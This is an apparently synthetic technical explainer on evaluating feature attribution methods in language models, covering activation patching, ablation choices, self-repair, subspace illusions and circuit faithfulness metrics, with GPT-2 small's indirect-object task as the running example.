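# Evaluating feature attribution methods for locating causally important features in language models

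## Language models, their internal features and circuits

Feature attribution inside a language model means scoring the model's internal units, called *features*, by how much each one contributed to a particular output. A feature may be a single neuron, or a direction that a second network has learned from the model's activations. Researchers use the scores to find the small part of a model that produces a behaviour, such as choosing a verb form or recalling a capital city. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Older attribution methods, such as saliency maps, score the input instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that such methods indicate which words or pixels matter for a prediction but not how the model processes them.

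### One prompt through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, as is GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the natural next word is "Mary". This task has since become a standard test case.

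The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; this prompt gives 14. Each token becomes a vector of 768 numbers encoding the token and its position. That vector is the starting value of the *residual stream*, a running total kept separately at every position. Each layer $\ell$ adds two terms to it, an attention output $a_\ell$ and an MLP output $m_\ell$:

$$r_\ell = r_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

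Each layer adds to the vector at a position without overwriting it, so the final vector is the original embedding plus everything the layers have added. We can therefore ask what one component contributed. A rescaling step called layer normalisation complicates the sum a little, because each component receives a rescaled copy of the vector.

Attention moves information between positions. GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads in each layer. At each position, a head computes attention weights over that position and earlier ones, uses them to average vectors from those positions, and adds a linear transformation of the average to the stream. In the example, a few heads in late layers, which Wang and colleagues call name movers, act at the final token. They place an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name and copy it towards the output. Earlier heads detect that "John" has occurred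 twice and reduce the name movers' attention to it.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It projects the stream $r$, as it stands after attention, into a wider vector $h$, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each entry, and projects the result back down:

$$h = \sigma(W_1 r + b_1), \qquad m = W_2 h + b_2$$

A *neuron* is one entry of $h$. GPT-2 small has 3,072 in each layer, four times the width of the stream. A neuron's activation is a single number that scales a fixed column of $W_2$, and the neuron adds this scaled column to the stream. Usage of the term varies, which causes confusion. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses "neuron" for any coordinate axis of an activation vector, including the coordinates of $m$, where the down-projection has already mixed the entries of $h$ together. Results about one kind of unit may not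 hold for the other.

After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the last position into *logits*, one number for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these into probabilities.

An attribution has to explain a single number, the *metric*. The usual choice is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 across 100,000 prompts of this kind, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one. The average probability of the right name was 49%, because many other words could also follow.

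The logit difference cancels any effect that raises both names' logits equally, such as that of components that detect that a name should come next. It is also nearly linear in the residual stream, so a component's contribution to it hardly depends on what the others have added. Probabilities are less consistent, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting level, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. They also warn that the logit difference can give a false positive when the model initially favours the wrong answer, because an intervention that simply damages the model pushes its outputs towards uniform and so improves the logit difference. Looking at the two logits separately exposes this. The logit difference can also include a fixed bias towards one name. In *Attribution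 Patching*, Nanda found that GPT-2 small favours "John", the more common token, by about 1 logit regardless of context, a third of the total difference in his examples. Averaging over prompts with the names exchanged removes this bias.

### Neurons and learned features

Many neurons respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, a property known as polysemanticity. The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. A single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$, represents two features, each either 0 or 1. A positive $h$ indicates the first feature and a negative $h$ the second. The code fails only when both features are present and cancel to zero, which hardly ever happens if each is rare.

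Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without it. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features at right angles to each other, turned 45 degrees from the neuron axes, so that each neuron responds to both features even though the features do not overlap. Whatever the cause, a high attribution score on a polysemantic neuron does not show which of its concepts mattered.

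Neurons do have one advantage, which is that the nonlinearity $\sigma$ acts on each of them separately. Their axes therefore have a special role in the computation, unlike any axis in the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this property and experimental evidence to argue, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that researchers gave up on neurons too early.

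The main alternative is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a separate network trained on activations from one place in the model. Given an activation vector $x$, its encoder computes a much longer vector $f(x)$, and its decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from that:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

In the standard version, training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x)\rVert_1$. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total activation and so drives most entries of $f(x)$ to zero. Writing $v_i$ for the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ gives the decomposition that attribution methods use:

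$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b_{\text{dec}} + \varepsilon(x)$$

Each $v_i$ is the direction of one *learned feature*, $f_i(x)$ is that feature's activation, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the reconstruction error. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) gives a hypothetical example in which an SAE splits the model's activation at the last word of "Sally threw the ball to me" into a "personal pronoun" feature, an "indirect object" feature and a "playing sports" feature. Training yields only the directions, and people or programs name each feature afterwards by inspecting the texts on which it fires.

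The model computes with $x$, not $\hat{x}$, so an attribution over learned features must either score the error term $\varepsilon(x)$ as one more unit or leave out part of the computation. Marks and colleagues scored it. They trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small open model, and the errors made up 1–15% of the variance in the activations. A *transcoder* is similar to an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from its input.

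### Circuits

One run of a model can be described as a graph. Its *nodes* are computational units, such as attention heads, neurons or learned features, and its *edges* are the routes by which one unit's output reaches another. The same unit at two token positions usually counts as two nodes, because it may have a different function at each. A *circuit* is a part of this graph proposed to be responsible for a behaviour.

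The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the "Mary" prompt contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, or 1.1% of all head-position pairs. One chain of edges runs from the heads that detect the repeated name, through heads that suppress attention to it, to the name movers and on to the logits. Other circuits are only lists of nodes, which is what ranking units by score and keeping the highest usually produces.

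Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits for a capability, which should reproduce the model's performance across a dataset, from circuits for a single prompt. A unit that is decisive on one prompt can have no average effect across a dataset.

### Activity, information and causal effect

Descriptions of features often conflate three claims: that a feature is active, that it carries information, and that it changes the output. An example using a sentence adapted from *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) shows that some of these claims can be true while others are false. After "The boy that held the keys", a model should prefer "goes" to "go". A suitable counterfactual input is a matched prompt that differs in one respect, here "The boys that held the keys". The table below lists four hypothetical features at the word "keys", with invented numbers.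 The last column gives the change in the logit difference, "goes" minus "go", when an experimenter runs the model on the first prompt but gives that one feature its activation from the second.

| Feature at "keys" | Activation, "boy" | Activation, "boys" | Change in metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current word is a plural noun | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Trace of subject number that no later layer uses | 3 | 0 | 0 |
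| The subject is singular | 4 | 0 | −2.5 |
| The subject is plural | 0 | 4 | −1.5 |

The plural-noun feature is the most active on the original sentence, but it holds no information about the subject. The subject's number can be read from the unused trace, but altering the trace does not change the metric. The singular-subject feature is active, carries information about the subject, and affects the metric when altered. The plural-subject feature is inactive on the original sentence but changes the metric when switched on, so a search restricted to active features would miss it.

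A feature's causal effect also depends on the comparison used to measure it. The plural-noun feature scores zero because its activation is identical in both sentences. But setting its activation to zero might well change the prediction if later layers use the feature to find the end of the noun phrase.

Trained models show the same separations. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a learned feature in a Gemma 2 model that fires reliably on the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately did not make the model write the word, and amplifying it strongly produced "school school school". Another feature promoted words for hair but scored zero on the paper's measure of whether a feature fires on the words it represents. Features rarely scored high on both firing on words and promoting them. However, the paper's output score measures only whether a feature promotes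 particular words, so a feature that affects the output through later layers can score low and still matter.

Researchers usually detect information in a model's activations with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read some property from them. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model had answered wrongly, a probe on the final layer still recovered the right answer 74% of the time. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) removed groups of learned features from Gemma 2 9B while it judged statements true or false. Removing features that both weighed heavily in a truth probe and had a strong estimated influence on the model's answer flipped up to 27% of answers. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When they repeated the experiment over five resamples of the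 data, the gap between the first two groups narrowed to 10.5% against 5.9%, but the order held.

A probe's failure to find a property is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. Lasri and colleagues argue that a property must be extractable from a representation before the model can use it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) seems to contradict this. In image models that count objects, replacing some tokens changed the prediction, even though probes found little information about the count in those tokens. Both can be right if the probes were too simple or looked in only one place. For example, if a model encodes two features as $h = f_1 - f_2$, the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, while a nonlinear readout becomes nearly perfect as they grow rarer.

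### Two standards of success, and the cost of exactness

An attribution score is supposed to track causal effect, and there are two common ways to check whether it does. *Faithfulness* evaluates a chosen set of units, the circuit. The experimenter keeps the circuit intact, replaces all other activations with uninformative values such as averages, and measures how much of the metric remains. *Patching agreement* evaluates the scores themselves by comparing each unit's score with the result of *activation patching*, which replaces that unit's activation, as in the table above, and reruns the model.

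A method can do well on one standard and badly on the other. Suppose either of two units is enough to produce the answer. Replacing just one of them changes nothing, so a method that scores both at zero agrees perfectly with activation patching. But a circuit built from those scores would omit both units and fail to produce the answer.

Patching every unit would measure their individual effects exactly, but the number of runs grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each of 12 layers, or 36,864 in total. The "Mary" prompt has 14 positions, so patching each neuron at each position takes 516,096 runs. Arora and colleagues used 300 prompt pairs for each of their tasks, which would bring the total to about 155 million runs for one behaviour in a very small model. Skipping positions before the first word that differs, where the two prompts give identical activations, reduces this only by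 a constant factor. Estimating all the effects at once from gradients is therefore appealing. Nanda calculates that for GPT-2 XL and a 100-token prompt, patching every attention head at every position takes about 30,000 times as much computation as the gradient estimate.

Even the full 155 million runs would measure only each neuron's individual effect. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small could still perform the task after they disabled any one MLP layer after the first, but not after they disabled all of those layers together. Testing neurons two at a time on the single "Mary" prompt would take about 133 billion runs.

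## Measuring a feature's causal effect by intervening on it

Activation patching needs a prompt $x$, a counterfactual input $x'$ and a metric $m$. The "Mary" prompt belongs to a task that Wang and colleagues call indirect object identification (IOI), because the model must name the person who receives the object. One counterfactual is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". It changes only the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer.

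### The patching procedure

The experimenter first runs the model on $x'$ and saves the activation $u(x')$ of the unit in question. A second run, on $x$, gives the ordinary value of the metric. In the third run the model processes $x$ again, but at unit $u$ the experimenter writes in the saved value, and all later layers compute with it. The unit's effect is the resulting change in the metric, averaged over many prompt pairs:

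$$\Delta_u = \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')}\Big[\, m\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(u = u(x'))\big) - m(x) \,\Big]$$

The $\mathrm{do}$ notation comes from causal inference and marks a value the experimenter imposes rather than one the model computes. A negative $\Delta_u$ means the unit's original activation favoured the right answer.

This version, which puts counterfactual activations into the original run, is called *noising*. *Denoising* does the reverse, running the model on the counterfactual prompt and restoring one activation from the original run. Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether an activation is necessary to keep a behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it. The two can give very different results. For example, restoring a late unit may recover the answer even though the units before it are still processing the counterfactual prompt, because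 the saved activation already reflects what those units computed on the original prompt.

The choice of counterfactual determines which units patching can detect. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) denoised each attention head of GPT-2 small in turn. Using the logit difference, they detected only one of the three name movers, the heads that copy the right name to the output, when they changed only the second "John". They detected all three with almost every variant of the method when they changed the other two names instead.

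Wang and colleagues used a third option, replacing all three names with unrelated ones, as in "Alice and Bob ... Carol". No name is then repeated, which exposes the heads that detect repetition. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ranked all 144 heads by their noising effects. One of the four induction heads, which help detect the repeated name, ranked second with three unrelated names, but all four fell outside the top 26 with swapped names.

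### Choosing the replacement value

A matched prompt is not always available, and researchers often use a more generic replacement. They usually call this *ablation*.

| Ablation | Value written in | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Needs no data and removes the unit's whole contribution | Later layers may rely on the unit's usual level |
| Mean | Average over reference prompts | Removes what varies and keeps what is constant | Possibly a value that no prompt produces |
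| Resample | Value from a random prompt | Natural for the unit taken alone | Can insert information about the other prompt |
| Counterfactual | Value from a matched prompt | Changes one property and controls for others | Needs a matched prompt, and misses whatever both prompts share |
| Optimal | The constant that does least damage | Adds as little disruption as possible | Needs a separate optimisation for each unit |

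Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a unit's value can harm a model's predictions. The replacement deletes information the model needed, and it may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. Only the harm from deletion reflects the unit's importance. Their optimal ablation uses the constant $a^*$ that keeps the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones, averaged over the task. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, none of them better than $a^*$. Any extra damage from such a replacement must therefore come from spoofing.

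On the IOI task this extra damage was large. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 17.7% of that from resampling and 33.0% of that from mean ablation. Li and Janson also correlated each method's ranking of components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, and found correlations of 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.907 for optimal ablation. Wang and colleagues had also found zero ablation noisy. They used means over prompts with three unrelated names, which keep the information that a name is present but remove which name it is. They computed each mean within a single sentence template, because the same position can hold different parts of speech in different templates.

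Zero ablation can still make sense for testing whether a model can manage without a component at all. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) used it on reasoning models after mean ablation had barely distinguished one group of heads from another in a pilot. The choice of ablation method may not matter much for decisive components. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), zero, mean and resample ablation agreed to within seven points on how often removing such components broke a prediction. The choice made a much larger difference when the experimenters kept only those components and replaced everything else, as in tests of whole circuits.

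Steering goes further than ablation by pushing an activation beyond its natural range. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all these interventions on one scale. Let $\mu$ be the midpoint between a unit's activations on the two prompts. Writing in the value $v$ then gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(\mu - v)}{u(x') - u(x)}$$

The dose is $+1$ at the original activation, 0 at the midpoint and $-1$ at the counterfactual activation. If a unit's activation is 4 on the original prompt and 3 on the counterfactual, zero ablation is a dose of $-7$ and moves the activation four times as far as the counterfactual would. If the two values are swapped, zero ablation is a dose of $+7$, which exaggerates the original signal instead of removing it. Zeroing a unit across a dataset therefore mixes doses of different sizes and signs.

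Steering deliberately pushes the intervention to an extreme, below $-1$. It can show that a direction can drive the output, even when the direction is inactive on the prompt and zero ablation would change nothing. But it is a poor guide to how much the unit normally contributes. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiments, responses were close to linear between $-1$ and $+1$ but levelled off beyond $-1$.

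### Metric, position and path

The logit difference is also better than probability at detecting units that harm performance. Two attention heads in GPT-2 small, the negative name movers, push the model away from the correct name. In Zhang and Nanda's swapped-name experiment, the model gave the original answer a probability of only 0.03 on the counterfactual prompt, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. One of the two heads scored −0.022, which was too small to distinguish from noise, so the probability metric missed it. With three unrelated names, the starting probability was 0.0005 and the metric missed both heads, but the logit difference could still detect them.

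The experimenter must also decide whether to patch a unit at one token position or at all of them. Patching all positions together takes a single run and measures the unit's total effect, but does not show where the unit acts. Patching one position at a time does show this, but it can miss a unit whose activations at two positions carry the same information, and adding up the separate results does not solve the problem. Zhang and Nanda saw the same problem across layers when they patched neighbouring MLPs in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts. Patching windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers together gave peak effects 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects.

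Standard patching measures a *total* effect, because all later layers respond to the change. A *direct* effect counts only what the unit itself contributes to the output. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) describes a simple way to compute it by subtracting the unit's output from the residual stream just before the final normalisation and adding its output from the other run. The indirect effect is the total minus the direct effect.

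Wang and colleagues generalised this with *path patching*, which changes a head's output only as certain later components receive it. They used it to show that four heads influence the answer by changing which tokens the name movers attend to. Their direct paths may pass through MLPs but not through other attention heads, so whether an effect counts as direct depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. Direct effects are useful for finding the units that write the answer, but the total effect is the right quantity for predicting what would happen if a unit's activation were different.

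### When single-unit effects mislead

In this example, features $a$ and $b$ each equal 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. The table shows how noising changes the metric for three hypothetical models, each with a metric of 2 before noising.

| How the metric depends on the features | Patch $a$ | Patch $b$ | Sum | Patch both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate contributions, $a + b$ | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
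| Either is enough, $2\max(a,b)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Both are needed, $2ab$ | −2 | −2 | −4 | −2 |

Noising both features together always removes the whole metric. When either feature is enough (an OR gate), noising each one separately has no effect, so the single effects sum to zero. When both are needed (an AND gate), each feature is credited with the whole effect, and the sum is double the true total. Denoising reverses these errors, because restoring one feature recovers the whole metric in the OR case and none of it in the AND case. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that, in circuits built from such gates, noising cannot recover every edge into an OR gate and denoising cannot recover every edge into an AND gate.

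Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces this difficulty to counterfactual theories of causation, which define a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. These theories miss causes when several are present and each is sufficient alone. Mueller adds that counterfactual dependence is generally not transitive in neural networks. Changing one unit may alter a second, and changing the second may alter the output, even though changing the first does not affect the output. We therefore can't establish a chain of influence by testing each link separately.

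Vaidyanathan and colleagues turn the disagreement between noising and denoising into a measurement. Let $N$ be the drop in the metric from noising a unit and $D$ the gain from denoising it. Then $N = D + I$, where

$$I = m(x) - m\big(x' \mid \mathrm{do}(u = u(x))\big) - m\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(u = u(x'))\big) + m(x')$$

The interaction $I$ measures how much the unit's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. For either feature in the table, it is 0 in the first model, −2 in the second and +2 in the third. On IOI prompts, one name mover had the largest denoising effect of any head, 2.575, but its noising effect, 0.294, ranked only twelfth.

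Interactions shrink when the two prompts are similar, because they depend on how far the patch moves the unit and how far the change of prompt moves everything else. In GPT-2 small, the noising and denoising rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.919 when the counterfactual prompt swapped the names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15. A similar counterfactual prompt makes single-unit effects more consistent between noising and denoising, but it hides units such as the induction heads.

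Groups of attention heads can also interact. Replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raised the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but lowered it by 1.08, towards the wrong name, when the circuit was disabled.

### Self-repair

In trained models, redundancy often appears as *self-repair*, in which later components make up for part of an ablation. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, now wrote the name to the output. They suspected that this was due to dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network and so could train it to compensate for missing parts. Dropout isn't a sufficient explanation,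 because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found later layers compensating for ablated attention layers in models trained without it. Heimersheim and Nanda put that compensation at about 70% of the lost contribution.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the measurement to single heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components made up the other 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly across tokens, sometimes exceeding the head's original contribution.

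The final layer normalisation possibly accounted for 30% of the self-repair. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the residual stream reduces the stream's norm, and normalisation then scales up what is left. Zero-ablating one head in Pythia-160M could even raise the correct logit on tokens where the head had been supporting it. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably had no single explanation.

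In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name movers, and the logit difference fell by 0.28 from 2.57. Removing the eight backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. They then tested whether a ranking of heads could pick out the backups, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by single ablation scored 0.603, while ranking them by how much each head's effect grew once the name movers were gone scored 0.941. The second ranking works only if the researcher already knows which heads to remove first. When other sets of three heads that did similar damage were removed instead, the average score was 0.40.

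Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating units are *counterweights*, which oppose the main signal in the undamaged model and oppose it less as it weakens, rather than units that switch on in response to damage. They tested this on true-or-false judgements in four models, where one or two neurons accounted for over half of the total effect. One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B contributed −5.7 to the verdict normally and +8.7 under a large dose. Of 81 downstream units, 68 changed in proportion to the dose, and 52 of those were counterweights. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined, well below Rushing and Nanda's 30%, but the two figures come from different tasks and different units.

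Evidence from other models and tasks suggests that counterweights are part of the explanation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports removing ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier text, from Pythia-410M one at a time. As more were removed, backup heads contributed more and heads that normally suppress copying lost their effect. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the supposed backups had about the same effect with or without the name movers. Without the name movers, the effect of a fourth grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and a fifth went from harming the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. Whether backups strengthen or counterweights weaken, a small effect from ablating one unit is weak evidence that the unit does little in the intact model.

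### Unnatural activations and the subspace illusion

Any intervention can put a model into a state that no real prompt produces, even when each activation is normal on its own. The best-known example is causal tracing, an early form of patching that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 to locate stored facts. They corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its subject, and found that the patching effect in GPT-2 XL peaked in the MLPs of the early-middle layers. When Zhang and Nanda swapped in a different subject instead of adding noise, the peak near layer 16 was no longer prominent. Peaks were two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

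Zhang and Nanda give tentative evidence from the IOI task that noise disrupts the mechanism under study. The name movers normally place 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Under a name swap they attend just as strongly to the other name, but under noise they place 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swaps wherever the prompts allow them. Less drastic methods can also produce unnatural states. Grant, Han and colleagues observed such states with mean-difference patching and sparse autoencoders, among other methods, in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), but they stress that the presence of these states alone does not invalidate a result.

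A more specific problem arises when an experimenter patches a direction that combines several neurons. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) illustrates it with a network that has three hidden neurons. For an input $x$, let the hidden activations be $h = (x, 0, x)$ and the output $y = 2h_2 + h_3$. The first neuron varies with the input but is not connected to the output. The second is connected to the output but dormant, since it is always 0. Only the third carries the input's value to the output.

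Patching the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ from a run on input 3 into a run on input 1 changes the activations from $(1,0,1)$ to $(2,1,1)$. The output rises from 1 to 3, its value for input 3. This happens because the difference in the disconnected neuron between the two runs switches on the dormant neuron when patched along this direction, so the direction can appear to carry $x$ when it does not. Replacing the first two neurons' activations completely with those from the run on input 3 gives $(3,0,1)$, and the output stays at 1.

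The same thing can happen in a real model. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), Makelov and colleagues found a direction in one of GPT-2 small's MLPs that reduced the IOI logit difference by 46.7% when patched, compared with −8% for patching the whole MLP. An effect larger than the whole component's is a warning sign of an illusion but not proof, because a direction they considered genuine also had a larger effect than patching its whole site. They recommend removing the disconnected part of the direction and patching only the rest. If the effect remains, the direction is probably not an illusion.

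Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that they also disputed how common the illusion is in practice. Both points affect how suspicious to be of a particular result, but even if both are right, a successful patch does not show that the model normally uses that mechanism. Learned features are directions that may combine many neurons, so it makes sense to run the check on them.

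### What patching can serve as ground truth for

Apart from sampling error, activation patching measures exactly how much the chosen metric changes on the chosen prompts when a unit is set to a particular value and later layers are recomputed. It is therefore the right reference for methods that estimate the same quantity, such as attribution patching, which uses gradients instead of the extra runs. The comparison is fair only if both methods use the same prompt pairs, metric, replacement value and direction of patching. Otherwise, a perfect estimate of the denoising effect could look wrong when compared with noising results.

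Good agreement in an artificial model may not carry over to a trained one. Some benchmarks use transformers compiled from short programs with Tracr, so that the true circuit is known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interactions in 99 of 129 such models. Single-unit effects are much easier to interpret in these models than in GPT-2.

Patching units one at a time does not establish what happens when several change together. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) calculate how much remains undetermined. Suppose unit A feeds unit B through a linear connection. Patching A also changes B, while patching B leaves A unchanged, so the experiment never tests an altered A with B set independently. If the metric is a cubic polynomial in the two activations, 3 of the 10 dimensions in the space of such polynomials have no effect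 on the results. With five units, 40 of 56 dimensions have no effect.

This may not matter in a given circuit. Kadu and colleagues changed a head that directs the name movers' attention, held a name mover's output fixed, and then measured the name mover's effect again. The effect had changed by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run, and a preregistered repetition on 24 new prompts met their criteria in all eight sentence templates. They call the result exploratory, partly because the comparison with control heads was inconclusive. Still, the joint intervention showed that the effect carried over, which the single-unit scores could not have done.

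## Scoring a selected set of features

Patching, or an estimate of it that takes less compute, scores each unit separately. To build a circuit from these scores, researchers need a rule for selecting units and a test that changes many units at once.

### From scores to a circuit

The simplest rule keeps the $k$ units with the highest scores. Another keeps every unit whose score passes a threshold. Fixing $k$ makes it easier to compare methods, because their scores may be on different scales.

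If a positive score means that a unit supports the right answer, ranking by signed score selects only helpful units, while ranking by absolute value also selects units that push strongly against the answer. Some edges have scores that change sign between prompts. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry in which Nikankin and colleagues resampled the training prompts and discarded edges with unstable signs.

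Combining scores across token positions can also distort the ranking. If a unit scores +100 at one position and −100 at another, its sum is zero. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured this on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Summing across positions before taking absolute values, rather than after, changed 17.1% of the edges in the top 1%. Repeating one procedure on different subsets of the data changed only 3.9%. Sums can also favour an edge with small effects at many positions over one with a large effect at a single position.

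In circuits made of edges, the top $k$ edges may also fail to form a path from input to output. One remedy is to start at the logits and repeatedly add the highest-scoring edge that leads into the circuit built so far. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) needed this for only one of the methods they tested in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. But in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) got much worse results from plain top-$k$ selection on a copying task. In Pythia models above 160M parameters, the top edges by a gradient-based score recovered 2–15% of the model's accuracy. Circuits of the same size from ACDC, a search that patches edges one at a time and removes those with little effect, recovered 79–99%.

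The circuit then has to work on held-out prompts, since some units may score highly only because of particular words in the prompts used for selection. Arora and colleagues tested their circuits on 40 prompt pairs that they had not used for selection. Tuning the threshold as well requires a third set, so Bayat Makou and colleagues split their data 70/15/15. Marks and colleagues left the first layers intact and measured their circuits from layer 2 onwards, because early layers mostly process specific words and the test prompts contained different words. Their scores therefore apply only to the later layers.

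### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $m(C)$ be the average metric when the units in circuit $C$ run normally and all others are ablated. $M$ is the full set of units, $\varnothing$ is the empty set, and $M \setminus C$ is the circuit's complement, meaning everything outside it. Marks and colleagues and Arora and colleagues use

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness}(C) = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

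The ideal values are 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness, so a *lower* completeness score is better despite the name.

Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 in the full model, 0.5 with everything ablated, 3.3 with only the circuit intact and 1.9 with only the complement intact. Faithfulness is $(3.3 - 0.5)/(4.0 - 0.5) = 0.8$, and completeness is $(1.9 - 0.5)/(4.0 - 0.5) = 0.4$. The circuit reproduces most of the behaviour, but it is missing something, because the complement alone still recovers 40% of the gap between the fully ablated and full models. If the units' contributions simply added up, the two scores would sum to 1, so completeness would be only 0.2. The extra 0.2 suggests that some units outside the circuit duplicate what the circuit computes.

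In the earlier gate example where either feature $a$ or feature $b$ is enough, a circuit containing only $a$ has a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1 because $b$ is enough on its own. When both features are needed, the same circuit scores 0 on both measures, so good completeness means little without good faithfulness. Mueller and colleagues similarly object that it is easy to destroy performance without ablating the whole circuit.

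A circuit can have perfect faithfulness and completeness scores and still be missing a unit. Let the metric be $2a\max(b,c)$, with each unit equal to 1 normally and 0 when ablated. The circuit $\{a,b\}$ has a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness is 0, the ideal score, because the metric is 0 without $a$. But the circuit omits $c$, which can fully substitute for $b$. Wang and colleagues' original, stricter definition of completeness would detect this, because it required the circuit and the full model to behave alike after losing any subset of the circuit's units. Here, removing $b$ reduces the circuit's metric to 0 but leaves the full model's at 2. However, a circuit of $n$ units has $2^n$ subsets, so researchers can check only a sample of them.

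*Minimality* means that the circuit contains no unnecessary units. In Wang and colleagues' version, every unit $v$ in $C$ must make a difference after the removal of some set $K$ of other circuit units:

$$\big|\,m(C \setminus K) - m(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))\,\big| \text{ is large for some } K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}$$

This lets backup units count, since a redundant unit matters once its partner is removed. Bayat Makou and colleagues use a simpler measure, the share of the model's edges that the circuit keeps. It can show that one circuit is smaller than another, but not that either is as small as possible. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models to concentrate a behaviour in few edges, tests whether its own circuits are minimal. In its median IOI circuit, only 15% of edges mattered individually. Seven circuits were small enough to check every subset, and five of them contained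 a smaller subset that was also faithful.

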